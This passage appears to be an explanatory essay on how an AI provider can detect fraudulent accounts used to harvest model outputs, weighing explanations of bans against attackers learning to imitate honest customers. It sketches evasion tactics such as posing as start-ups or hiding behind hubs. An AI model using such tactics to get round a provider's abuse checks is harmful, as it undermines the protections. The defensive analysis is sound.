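If a provider spares accounts that look like a class, an agency or a start-up, attackers have a reason to imitate one. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programs and start-up organizations, and it has strengthened verification for all three. Explaining a ban could also help attackers avoid the next one.

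An explanation gradually loses value as attackers learn to imitate it. Suppose 90% of innocent businesses can show both a company registration and a working website, and 10% of an attacker's accounts can. Showing both divides the odds of guilt by nine. If attackers adapt until 45% of their accounts can show both, doing so still halves the odds. The evidence stops helping only when attackers can show both as often as honest customers can.

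Secrecy also protects the provider less than it might seem, because an operator with 5,000 accounts can compare those that survive with those that don't. The dental start-up has only one account and one unexplained notice, so saying nothing can leave innocent customers knowing less than the operators the provider is targeting. That is a good reason to tell customers what they are accused of, but not the exact signals used, since those would save even a large operator some guesswork.

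Many safeguards give attackers no excuse to use because they don't depend on what the customer says. A provider can test its rules on old records, give less weight to links through hubs, judge each account separately and delete links it has found to be false. Attackers who knew the details could still exploit some of these safeguards, for example by hiding behind hubs, so the provider needs other evidence about accounts that use hubs.

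Evidence that an attacker must produce separately for every account is also fairly reliable. One person can set up a convincing fake agency, but inventing 5,000 businesses with different customers and years of varied work is much harder. Identity documents offer some of this protection, although they don't show whether their owners are acting for somebody else. A written explanation or a simple website offers the least protection, because an attacker can copy it thousands of times.

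New customers are the hardest to protect. A student who opened an account yesterday and shares an address with a banned actor has no history, and the actor's next account would look the same. The provider can cap usage on both accounts and watch what they do. The actor could behave like a student for months, but would get very little training data under the cap.
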